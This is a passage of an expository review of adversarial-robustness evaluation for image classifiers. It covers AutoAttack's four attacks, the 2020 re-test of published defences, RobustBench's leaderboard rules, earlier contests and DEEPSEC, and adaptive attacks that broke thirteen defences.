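Whenever the algorithm halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far. Shorter steps search a smaller area, so it makes sense to search near the best image found. The evaluator sets only the total number of steps, and the checkpoints adjust to it.

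Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 4.5% on the model from Mustafa and colleagues and to 1.9% on the one from Chan and colleagues, close to the results of the best fixed step size in both cases. Croce and Hein found that, with the cross-entropy loss, it matched or beat six versions of PGD on 36 of 49 models. On one of the others, it left 69.4% accuracy, while PGD with very large steps left 62.5%. They suspect that such defences distort the loss so badly that a nearly random search with huge steps works better than a careful one. Both figures for that model were still far too high, since the full set of attacks reduced its accuracy to 36.5%.

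### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

For the second fault, Croce and Hein designed the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, loss:

DLR = −( z_y − the largest wrong logit ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ is the largest logit and z₍₃₎ the third largest. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives (500, 300, 100, 0) and a loss of −200/400, which is also −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the loss either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and is positive when it is wrong. If the attack changes the logits to (4, 4.5, 1, 0), the loss is 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14.

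The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second largest would make it equal to the numerator on every correctly classified image. The loss would then be −1 for all of those images, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to produce one particular wrong class t:

−( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎) )

The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes that the model scores highest on the original picture. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so nine targets cover every possible mistake. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, nine targets cover under 1% of the possible mistakes, but probably the easiest ones. The attack succeeds if the model assigns the picture to any wrong class. Croce and Hein compared it with an untargeted version that had five restarts, and the targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36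 models outside MNIST. On one model, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 35.9%.

The DLR version of Auto-PGD was the most reliable of the four attacks. In the main re-test, it was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, while the cross-entropy version was once 89 points behind. AutoAttack keeps the cross-entropy version partly because it works best on defences that use randomness. These defences may classify the same image differently each time, so it helps to keep lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the first mistake.

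### Two attacks that search differently

Auto-PGD searches for the highest loss within the budget. FAB, the "fast adaptive boundary" attack from Croce and Hein's 2019 paper, searches for the smallest change that produces an error, and succeeds if that change is within the budget.

FAB treats the network as if it were linear near the current picture, so that the boundary between two classes is flat. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary with class t is then:

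|z_y − z_t| / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_t‖₁

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The same rule gave a distance of 0.03/0.75 = 0.04 to the boundary of the two-input cat and dog model. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so FAB takes the same steps whatever the scale of the logits.

A real network's boundary is curved, so one jump rarely lands in the right place. FAB finds two points on a flat approximation of the boundary, the one nearest to the current picture and the one nearest to the original. It moves to a weighted mixture of the two, overshooting slightly to cross the boundary. The second point, whose weight is at most a tenth on CIFAR-10, keeps the search from drifting away from the original. If the model now gives a wrong answer, FAB saves the picture, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and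 starts again from there. Repeating this takes it along the boundary towards the closest error it can find. The original form of FAB needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation on ImageNet, so AutoAttack runs it against nine target classes as well. The original form cut the accuracy of the network from Pang and colleagues to 0.3% without any rescaling.

Square Attack uses no gradients at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built it on random search, a method from the 1960s that tries a random change and keeps it if things improve. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack works as follows:

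1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with its colours shifted up or down by the full budget. Image networks are especially sensitive to such stripes.
2. Choose a square at a random position and set each of its colour channels to either the upper or the lower limit of the allowed range.
3. Ask the model for its scores. Keep the square if the correct class's lead over the best wrong class has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
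4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model is wrong or the queries run out.

AutoAttack gives Square Attack 5,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 picture, 32 pixels wide, the squares it changes start about 29 pixels wide and end at about 4. The attack works much better than trying random changes within the allowed limit, because each success builds on the previous ones. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of this kind. Masked gradients can't stop it, but it needs the model's scores, not just its final answer.

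### Why the best attack on each picture counts

Different attacks often fool a model on different pictures, so the four results have to be combined picture by picture. Suppose the attacks try ten pictures, all of which the model gets right when nobody interferes:

| Attack | Pictures it breaks | Accuracy left by this attack alone |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 60% |
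| FAB | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 60% |
| Square Attack | 1, 6 | 80% |

The average of the last column is 65%, and the strongest single attack leaves 60%. But an allowed change exists that fools the model on each of pictures 1 to 6, so robust accuracy can't be above 40%. A real attacker needs only one method to work on the picture in front of him. AutoAttack therefore counts a picture as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it:

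measured robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ minₐ cᵢₐ

Here cᵢₐ is 1 if the model still classifies picture i correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't.

Averaging would also let weak attacks make a defence look better. If somebody added a fifth attack that broke nothing, the average in this example would rise from 65% to 72%, while the worst-case score would stay at 40%, because adding an attack can never raise the worst-case score.

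The four attacks run one after another, each only on the images where every earlier attack failed. This gives the same score as running all four on every image and takes less computation.

### The 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 defences, most of which had appeared at recent leading conferences. They tested each model at a budget its own paper had used. For 48 of the 49 models that didn't use randomness, the measured robust accuracy was below the published figure. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models, from ten papers, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. For most of the others, the drop was less than six points.

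The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 52.84%, slightly above the published 52.81%. They had tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per picture, whereas AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks use a total of 1,000 per picture.

Four of the CIFAR-10 results show why one attack would not have been enough. They cover the adversarial training of Mądry's group, the stronger-looking of two models from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2019), the network from Pang and colleagues, and k-winners-take-all, by Xiao and colleagues. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest signals in each layer, so the network's output jumps abruptly as the input changes. The figures are percentages of pictures still classified correctly.

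| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

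FAB found no adversarial examples against k-winners-take-all, whose accuracy without an attack is 79.28%. Square Attack did best against this defence because it doesn't need a smooth output. On the network from Pang and colleagues, Square Attack did worse than the published test, while the DLR attack and FAB each reduced accuracy to zero.

The re-test also changed the ranking. Of the 25 models tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest published robust accuracies were 68.7%, for a method by Zhang and Xu, and 66.9%, for bilateral adversarial training. Mądry's group had reported only 47.04%. Under the same four attacks, Mądry's model kept 44.0%, ahead of Zhang and Xu's with 36.5% and the bilateral model with 26.9%. Anyone choosing a method to build on by its published accuracy would have preferred two that were weaker than the one they were presented as improving on. This is the best argument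 for a common test, and it holds even if AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples, because the same attacks lowered some models' accuracy much further than their developers' own tests had.

Some of the results deserve less weight. The largest drop, from 64.25% to zero on MNIST, was on a model that Croce and Hein had retrained from the released code, so its developers could object that it was not the same model. But for 11 of the 13 largest drops, Croce and Hein used the developers' own publicly released trained models. Two of the 13 came from papers that ICLR had rejected. Some published figures also covered only part of the test set, which could explain a difference of a point or two but not one of 30. The sample may also understate how weak defences are, because it leaves out those of several researchers who didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code, and these may well be worse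 than average.

Croce and Hein had to modify their procedure for defences that use randomness, so these defences faced only approximately the same attacks as the others. The Auto-PGD attacks averaged the gradient over 20 runs of the model at each step, and Croce and Hein reported the mean accuracy over five runs. They found FAB unsuitable because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the misclassification. Measured accuracy was below the published figure in all nine tests, and more than 10 points below in seven. For five of those seven, Croce and Hein had to extrapolate the published figure from tables in the defence's paper, but those gaps range from 13 to 38 points, so extrapolation errors are unlikely to explain them all.

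In *Less is more*, a 2025 study, Melis, Scionis and colleagues questioned whether all four attacks are necessary. They switched parts of AutoAttack on and off against four models, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. On three adversarially trained networks, the two Auto-PGD attacks accounted for practically all the successes. Against one of these networks at 8/255, they succeeded on 32.2% of the pictures in about nine minutes. Adding FAB and Square Attack increased the total time to 41 minutes without changing the success rate. On a k-winners-take-all network, however, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

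Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two Auto-PGD attacks on ordinary robust models and saving the full set for cases where the evaluator suspects masked gradients. That makes sense for a developer who runs hundreds of tests on his own models, but it is a poor rule for judging other people's claims. Running the full set every time is worth the half hour of computing, because researchers often mask gradients by accident, and running it only on suspicion brings back the personal judgement that AutoAttack was meant to remove.

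### Which replies it removed

Defenders could not complain that AutoAttack had been specially tuned against their models, because Croce and Hein had fixed every setting in advance and used the same values across datasets. A model whose accuracy collapsed under those settings had been tested in the same way as its competitors.

AutoAttack also made it harder to defend a favourable result by citing one's own attack. Before 2020, a paper could report that PGD with a certain step size and number of steps had failed to break its defence, and a reader who doubted those choices had to repeat the work. Afterwards, the reader could ask for the AutoAttack figure, which takes a few lines of code to produce.

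In some cases, the objection that the attacker knew too much also failed. Three of the four attacks need full access to the model, but Square Attack needs only its output scores. Square Attack alone cut the robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all from a published 52.4% to 20.4%, so keeping the network's internals secret would not have protected it.

AutoAttack doesn't settle how far an attacker may change a picture (the budget) or how that change is measured (the norm). The defender's threat model has to supply both before the attacks can run. But stating these limits doesn't help much if each defender chooses how hard to search within them, so the threat model also needs to be paired with a fixed set of attacks.

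Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the strongest possible attack. A good score on it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and their follow-up on the k-winners-take-all defence shows how loose that bound can be. When they gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, instead of the 5,000 queries and one start it gets in AutoAttack, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, compared with 18.5% under the full AutoAttack.

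For one model, AutoAttack's upper bound was demonstrably close to the true robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had trained an MNIST classifier so that its robustness could be proved, and their certificates guaranteed at least 93.32% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it can have missed adversarial examples on at most 0.64% of the images. This result doesn't show how often AutoAttack's four attacks come this close, because few models have a certificate so near their measured accuracy, and a network designed to be easy to verify is probably also easy to attack properly.

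Researchers took up the test quickly. RobustBench made AutoAttack its standard evaluation in October 2020. In *AutoAttack*, the documentation for their code, Croce and Hein (2020) kept a list of published and re-tested figures for CIFAR-10. For twelve of the 2020 defences, the published figure is within 0.06 points of the re-test, and for seven of those it matches to the second decimal place. Different attacks on the same model would hardly ever agree so exactly, so those seven published figures most likely came from AutoAttack itself. Defenders' figures for these models now matched outsiders' measurements, but because both used the same test, their agreement was no longer independent evidence that the figures were right. Not every defence published in 2020 had been tested this way. The same list includes one by Jin and Rinard with a published robust accuracy of 71.22%, which AutoAttack reduced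 to 1.35%.

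## How a public leaderboard decides what counts

A shared test settles little if each team runs it on its own models and reports its own results. Someone has to test everyone's models under the same limits and publish the results in one place. RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues started in 2020, does this for image classifiers. Several groups had tried something similar in the previous three years, and many of RobustBench's rules address faults in those attempts.

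### Earlier contests and rankings

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST challenge*, invited the public to attack the digit classifier that Sharma and Chen later argued about. They released the training code and the architecture but kept the weights secret until October 2017, so attackers had to build their adversarial examples on other models. They published a digital fingerprint of the weights file so that anyone could check afterwards that they hadn't swapped the model. Attackers emailed altered versions of all 10,000 test digits. The group checked that no pixel had changed by more than 0.3 and counted how many digits the model still got right.

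The best of these blind attacks left 92.76% accuracy. Once the weights were public, the group opened a second ranking for white-box attacks. The group's own best attack left 89.62%, and in almost four years outsiders lowered this only to 88.00%. That is good evidence that the model withstands changes of up to 0.3. But the challenge ranked attacks on a single model, so it gave no way to compare that model with anyone else's. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *CIFAR10 challenge*, used the same format for small colour pictures, with the 8/255 budget that RobustBench now uses. They hoped other defenders would open their models to attack in the same way.

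Contests could compare defences with each other. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe one that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They argued that testing a defence only against attacks prepared by the defender proves little, and that attacks from rival teams trying to win are more realistic. The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks, and used 5,000 previously unseen pictures. Attackers couldn't query the defences, so they had to make pictures likely to fool any classifier.

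The organisers ranked each defence by its average accuracy over all the attacks. The winner, a network that removes adversarial noise from pictures, averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against the most effective attack. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th. Kurakin and colleagues calculated these worst-case figures only after the contest and didn't use them in the ranking. In 2018, Athalye and Carlini reduced the accuracy of two computer-vision defences, including the winning method, to zero once they could attack them directly.

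Brendel, Rauber and colleagues designed the next year's contest, described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), to be harder on defenders. An attacker could send a model up to 1,000 inputs for each picture and see its answers. To score a model, the organisers took the smallest successful change that any of the five best attacks had found for each picture, then took the median over all the pictures, so the best attack replaced the average attack in the scoring. The rules also required each classifier to always give the same answer for the same picture and to classify every picture separately.

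Both contests had a closing date, and Croce and colleagues object that they could capture only the best defences of that moment. For example, the training method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) won the 2018 contest against about 2,000 submissions. The average change needed to fool it was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up. A CIFAR-10 model trained by the same method is 64th in Croce and colleagues' later list of 76 downloadable models.

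The RobustML website had no closing date. It listed defenders' claims alongside outsiders' evaluations, but it didn't require any standard attack, and volunteers didn't submit evaluations often enough to keep it up to date. Chen and Gu instead ran one attack of their own on a range of models. The attack uses only a model's final answers, and Croce and colleagues report that it tended to give higher robust accuracy than the defenders' own tests.

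Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC at the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy as a uniform platform for testing many attacks against many defences. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, argued that its results were fundamentally flawed. Croce and colleagues single out three of his criticisms: DEEPSEC averaged over attacks, tested defences under threat models they were not trained for, and used perturbation budgets that were far too large.

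Carlini points out that DEEPSEC's average score is the failure rate of an attacker who chooses attacks at random, which no real attacker would do. A score of 60% means the attacker fails 60% of the time if he first picks a type of limit at random (ℓ∞ with 50% probability, ℓ2 with 45%, and ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels, with 5%) and then picks at random among the attacks of that type. On CIFAR-10, the highest average went to a form of adversarial training that real attacks had already shown to be weaker than the one from Mądry's group. DEEPSEC also tested the Mądry method, which was designed for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, against attacks that obey entirely different limits, and it allowed ℓ∞ changes as large as 0.6, more than enough to turn any picture grey.

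The first fault Carlini raised would have spoiled the results even without the other three. DEEPSEC built its adversarial examples on an undefended model and tested every defended model on the same pictures, so no attack was aimed at the defence it was supposed to test. Its re-implementations of attacks and defences were also faulty. On one MNIST model, a simple one-step attack succeeded 30.4% of the time in DEEPSEC's version and 66% of the time in Carlini's. DEEPSEC's version of the Mądry defence used a smaller network, mixed in unaltered pictures and trained for 20 passes through the data, where the original needed 83. In one table, an attacker succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which should never happen.

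DEEPSEC was a central test run by people with no defence of their own to promote. Its mistakes were more serious because a bug in a shared test affects every defence's score at once. Carlini thought badly run experiments published as authoritative results were worse than no experiments.

### What a team must hand over

For each ranking, RobustBench fixes the pictures and the limit on how much an attack can change them. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar pictures sorted into 100 classes), the ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, and a separate ranking has an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier research. Developers trained the models in each ranking to resist that kind of attack, so they can't complain, as some developers could about DEEPSEC, that the test went beyond their claims.

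The maintainers made two compromises for ImageNet. Its validation set has 50,000 pictures, too many for an attack that needs heavy computation, so they drew 5,000 at random and published the list. Models also shrink or crop the pictures to different sizes before classifying them, so an attacker can change more pixel values in some models than in others. The maintainers apply the same limit of 4/255 at every size and treat the choice of size as part of the model's design. They concede that the attacks are therefore not fully comparable across models.

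To enter, a team needs a public paper or preprint describing its method. It must also give the maintainers the trained model, which can stay private, and the maintainers then run AutoAttack on it. A team that isn't ready to share its model may run AutoAttack itself and submit the result. The maintainers list that result as "unverified" and may delete it if the team never sends the model.

Chance hardly affects the scores. AutoAttack makes some random choices, so Croce and colleagues repeated the test four times on each of four models, and the standard deviation was never more than 0.02 percentage points. A single test took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on one graphics processor, and the most robust models took longest. In 2021 the leaderboard was cheap to run, because the maintainers used their universities' machines and paid two dollars a month for storage.

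Each entry has two robust accuracies, the AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, including attacks from outsiders. The second can only fall as people find better attacks. For most entries the two are nearly the same. The top model in 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its developers added another attack.

A model from Kang and colleagues shows why the second column is useful. They added a component based on differential equations to a classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues, meant to make it more stable under attack. The leaderboard lists the resulting model's robust accuracy as 64.20%, measured using AutoAttack combined with adversarial examples built on one of the Rebuffi models. It lists the original classifier at 66.56%. Both figures are upper bounds, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the component seems to have made the classifier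 slightly less robust, if it had any effect.

### Three kinds of model that cannot enter

The maintainers reject classifiers that have zero gradients, use random numbers when they answer, or run an optimization loop (a step-by-step search) on each picture before answering. They argue that such designs often block standard attacks without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack works reliably on them.

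AutoAttack would have to rely on Square Attack against a model with zero gradients, such as one that uses thermometer encoding. Square Attack works without gradients, and attacks of that kind are generally weaker. An expert can get round this with a smooth approximation, but has to work out a suitable one for each defence, which a fixed test can't do. Croce and colleagues add that they know of no defence relying only on zero gradients that comes close to the best models. If they are right, the leaderboard loses little by leaving such defences out.

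If a model calls a picture "cat" on one run and "dog" on the next, it isn't obvious whether an attacker has broken it, so robust accuracy needs a different definition for random models. Attackers usually average the gradient over many runs to deal with the randomness, but this isn't always enough. Excluding random models also rules out methods that add random noise to the input, which produce some of the best certificates. According to the project's documentation, designs that break the rules rarely improve robustness, except for defences with provable guarantees, but a random classifier with a valid proof is still ineligible.

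Some defences, such as Defense-GAN, contain an optimization loop. Defense-GAN searches for the closest match to the input that its generative model can produce, then classifies that match. To calculate a gradient, an attacker would have to trace each pixel's effect through every step of the search, which is very difficult or very slow. Evaluators therefore design loss functions by hand to attack defences of this kind.

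Croce and colleagues chose to report reliable figures for some defences rather than cover every defence with figures that might be badly wrong. They acknowledged that the exclusions could discourage some kinds of research, and they promised to lift each restriction once someone produced a reliable standard test for the models it keeps out. All three restrictions remain in a version of the project's documentation that lists models from 2024.

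This policy is sensible for a ranking, but it makes a defence's absence from the list poor evidence of weakness, since the defence's robustness may just be hard to measure.

### The warning flag

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a model that follows all three rules, as it did with the k-winners-take-all network by Xiao and colleagues. AutoAttack cut the network's robust accuracy from the published 52.4% to 18.5%. Square Attack caused more than 10 points of that drop after the gradient-based attacks had run, which is a known sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%.

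The maintainers turned this case into a rule. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below what the gradient-based attacks reached, which is more than 20 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The leaderboard flags the entry as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers run further attacks designed for that model and invite others to do the same. When they described the rule in 2021, the network from Xiao and colleagues was the only flagged entry. AutoAttack also prints a warning when a model appears to break one of the three entry rules.

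The threshold is low enough to catch quite mild cases of gradient masking, but only when Square Attack succeeds. If the gradient-based attacks and Square Attack both fail, there is no gap between their results to trigger a warning, so the absence of a warning is weaker evidence against gradient masking than a warning is for it.

### Who has to prove what

Before there was a leaderboard, a published accuracy figure stood until someone refuted it. Critics had to get hold of the model or rebuild it, find an attack that worked, and then argue with the developers over whether the attack was fair. Developers who shared nothing were therefore unlikely to be refuted.

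Defenders must fit their claim to a standard budget, supply the model and accept someone else's measurement before their method can appear in RobustBench's ranking as verified. Developers of the three excluded designs can't get a score at all until somebody invents a standard way to test such designs, so doubt about whether these defences work counts against them.

A model's AutoAttack score stands until someone finds a better attack, so it is then mostly up to attackers to show that the model is less robust. But this is much easier than it was. By 2021 they could download more than 80 of the models, each with two lines of code, and report a lower accuracy by filling in a form on the project's public issue page. They don't need to publish a paper or persuade the defence's developers. If the attack stays within the budget and the adversarial examples fool the model, the figure in the second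 column goes down.

The collection of models also helps people who design attacks. Many had been testing new attacks on just two well-known models, one from Mądry's group and one from the winner of the 2018 contest. On the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, the best attack was only 0.03 points ahead of the next best. Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become fitted to these two models and recommended comparing attacks on many more.

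Like RobustML, RobustBench depends largely on volunteers for its second column. But when no one volunteers, its readers have at least the results of four attacks that the defender didn't choose, whereas RobustML's readers had only the defender's word. The maintainers argue on the RobustBench website that robustness can mostly be estimated accurately without attacks built for each defence, as long as the entry rules keep out the difficult cases. They include the flag and the second column in case this is wrong.

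### Is anyone still keeping it up?

Croce and colleagues wrote that the leaderboard would be useful only if they kept adding new defences. They clearly did so for some years, as the number of downloadable CIFAR-10 models in the main ℓ∞ ranking rose from 39 in 2021 to 76 in a later version of the documentation. But the newest of those 76 date from 2024, and the last item under "News" is from May 2022. A third-party index of Croce and colleagues' code, compiled more than five years after the project began, recorded no changes in the previous 11 months.

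*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) tests several published models and gives their leaderboard positions. Three of them rank first, fifth and ninth on CIFAR-10, the same positions they hold in the documentation. This is limited evidence, but the top of the ranking had probably changed very little, if at all, since 2024. The maintainers may have slowed down, or nobody may have sent them a better model. Training one now takes far more computation than it used to, and Wang puts the figure for the leading CIFAR-10 model at more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Either way, researchers were still using the leaderboard as their reference.

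### Shortened versions of the test

Anyone can change AutoAttack's settings and still report the result as AutoAttack. Wang's paper, which proposes a new final layer for existing robust classifiers, does this openly. Because computing power was limited, it tests the classifiers on a quarter of the CIFAR pictures, uses 40 attack steps instead of 100, and omits FAB, one of the four standard attacks. The last two changes follow the released code of Bartoldson and colleagues, whose model is at the top of the leaderboard.

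Wang estimates that these changes raise scores by about 0.5 points. This fits the published figures for the paper's four existing CIFAR-10 models, which score between 0 and 0.6 points higher on the shortened test than on the leaderboard. Using fewer attacks or fewer steps makes the test weaker, so it tends to raise accuracy, but using fewer pictures can move accuracy in either direction, because the sample may happen to be easy or hard. With 2,500 pictures and a robust accuracy of around 70%, the typical sampling error is about 0.9 points, which is larger than the total difference Wang reports.

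The project's own tutorial tests a model with only the two Auto-PGD attacks, on only the first 50 pictures. The model scores 52%, compared with 59.53% on the leaderboard. Its score is lower on this much weaker test because those 50 pictures are harder than average for it.

Wang tests the old and new versions of each model with the same settings, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing the new version with the leaderboard. The new layer raises the leading CIFAR-10 model's score from 74.1% to 76.4%, a gain of 2.3 points. Measured against the leaderboard's 73.71%, the gain would be 2.7 points. Some of the other gains are small enough for the sample size to matter. On CIFAR-100, one model improves by 0.4 points, or about ten pictures out of 2,500.

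A bigger difficulty, even with shared settings, is that the new layer's abrupt decisions give standard attacks misleading gradients, as Wang acknowledges. The layer also compares each picture with averages from the batch being classified, so its answer can depend on the other pictures in the batch. The 2018 contest's rules would have barred it for that. To deal with the misleading gradients, Wang attacks two substitute models, the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, and then runs Square Attack on the new classifier itself. These may be good attacks, but Wang chose them and also designed the defence.

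## Whether fixed attacks can replace attacks built for the defence

Wang's attack on substitute models was adaptive, meaning it was designed for a particular defence. Hardly anyone thinks a defender should skip the standard tests, but researchers disagree about whether passing them is enough, especially for a defence unlike earlier ones.

### How a weak defence can pass a fixed test

AutoAttack tries only a few thousand of the allowed images around each CIFAR-10 picture. A model that was right on those few thousand and wrong on many of the rest would get a perfect score. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) generalise this into an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", which holds that for any attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Their simplest such defence is an undefended network with its final scores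 rounded very finely. The rounding masks the gradient but leaves nearly all of the model's mistakes in place.

That recipe would not work against Square Attack, which needs no gradients. But AutoAttack contains Square Attack because its designers knew about defences of this kind, and it may fail against kinds they did not anticipate.

The stand-in gradient that broke thermometer encoding works poorly against some newer defences. When a defence cleans up a picture before classifying it, attackers usually compute the gradient as if the cleaning step changed nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works well against blurring and JPEG compression, which leave a clean picture much as it was. It works badly against cleaning by diffusion models, image generators that turn noise into pictures step by step, because they alter even clean pictures considerably.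 Someone who tests a diffusion defence this way will get a high score for reasons unrelated to robustness.

Defenders also know the test in advance. If a team tries thirty designs and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score, it selects for robustness but also for anything else that makes AutoAttack fail, even if it acts in good faith.

Training against a weak attack has a similar effect. ME-Net, a 2019 defence, discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, using an attack that did not average over the random choice of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues found the combination less robust than adversarial training alone, presumably because the training attack missed the strongest adversarial examples.

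In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues said that resisting non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and they considered tests against such attacks "of very limited utility".

### Thirteen defences that had mostly tried

Defenders took much of this advice. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. To find out whether this testing meant the newer defences were robust, they chose thirteen from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, so if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported on every defence they chose, whatever the result.

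All thirteen turned out weaker than claimed, each under the threat model in its own paper. The developers of twelve confirmed the results and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The attackers needed no new techniques. For five of the defences, they give accuracy before and after at the same budget:

| Defence | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy left | What the attackers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Estimated the slope from 20,000 nearby points |
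| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | Removed steps that spoiled the gradient, and tried each wrong class as a target |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Took larger steps and many more of them, then added a newer attack |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | Tried to fool one detector at a time, not all of them |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% | Averaged the gradient over the random mixing of pictures |

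"Nearly all" slightly overstates the case for this sample, since Tramèr and colleagues say that three of the thirteen papers contain no explicit adaptive evaluation. The sample is also unrepresentative, because they looked for distinct ideas and so probably passed over plain variants of adversarial training, which are the defences most likely to survive.

Refuting the ensemble-diversity result hardly required an adaptive attack. The developers had run gradient attacks for only ten small steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, taking 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A fixed attack that sets its step size automatically, such as Auto-PGD, would probably have exposed most of the problem.

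### A staircase and a noise test

The k-winners-take-all network from Xiao and colleagues is the best case for comparing fixed attacks with attacks built for the defence, because Croce and Hein also tested it. Xiao and colleagues designed it to disable gradient attacks. They tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples taken from a separately trained copy.

Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss jumped around, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. So they plotted the network's scores along a line away from a picture, and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even though the plot covered changes to the picture of no more than 0.1%. The gradient described only the flat stretch the attack was on, so the attack could not use it to predict the next jump.

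The tread of a staircase is level too, but comparing heights several steps apart shows which way the stairs go up. The attackers similarly estimated the overall slope at each step of the attack, using 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture with a typical change of 8/255 per number. After 100 steps, accuracy had fallen to 0.16%.

AutoAttack had left 18.5%. Some of that gap is a matter of effort, since the custom attack used two million perturbed copies per picture, and RobustBench's maintainers closed more than half of it just by running Square Attack more times. (The two teams list slightly different published accuracies, so they may not have attacked exactly the same network.)

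The second case is harder for a fixed test to handle. Roth and colleagues' *The Odds are Odd*, from 2019, is a detector: it rejects suspicious pictures before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. It assumes that adversarial examples are more sensitive to noise than ordinary pictures. Write the classifier's lead as the logit of its chosen class minus that of some rival class. The detector computes:

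statistic = (lead on the input) − (average lead after adding random noise)

It rejects the input if the statistic is above a threshold for any rival class. With invented numbers and a threshold of 1:

| Input | Lead | Average lead with noise | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial example from PGD | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Adversarial example with the smallest possible change | 0.2 | −3 | 3.2 |

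The detector catches both PGD and attacks that look for the smallest change. PGD pushes the model's confidence in the wrong answer as high as it can, so that answer's lead over the others is abnormally large and can shrink a lot. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop right beside the boundary between two classes, where a little noise changes the answer.

Roth and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack, PGD averaged over the noise. Its adversarial examples were more robust to noise but were still classified with abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image xₜ from another class and searched for an altered input x′ with matching logits, by minimising ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖². A dog image altered in this way gets the scores of an ordinary cat image, so its top score leads the others by a normal margin.

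The detector was supposed to catch 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. It caught 17% of these, and none once the attackers also averaged over the noise. That detection rate is lower than the rate at which it rejects clean images. Hosseini and colleagues independently found a very similar attack.

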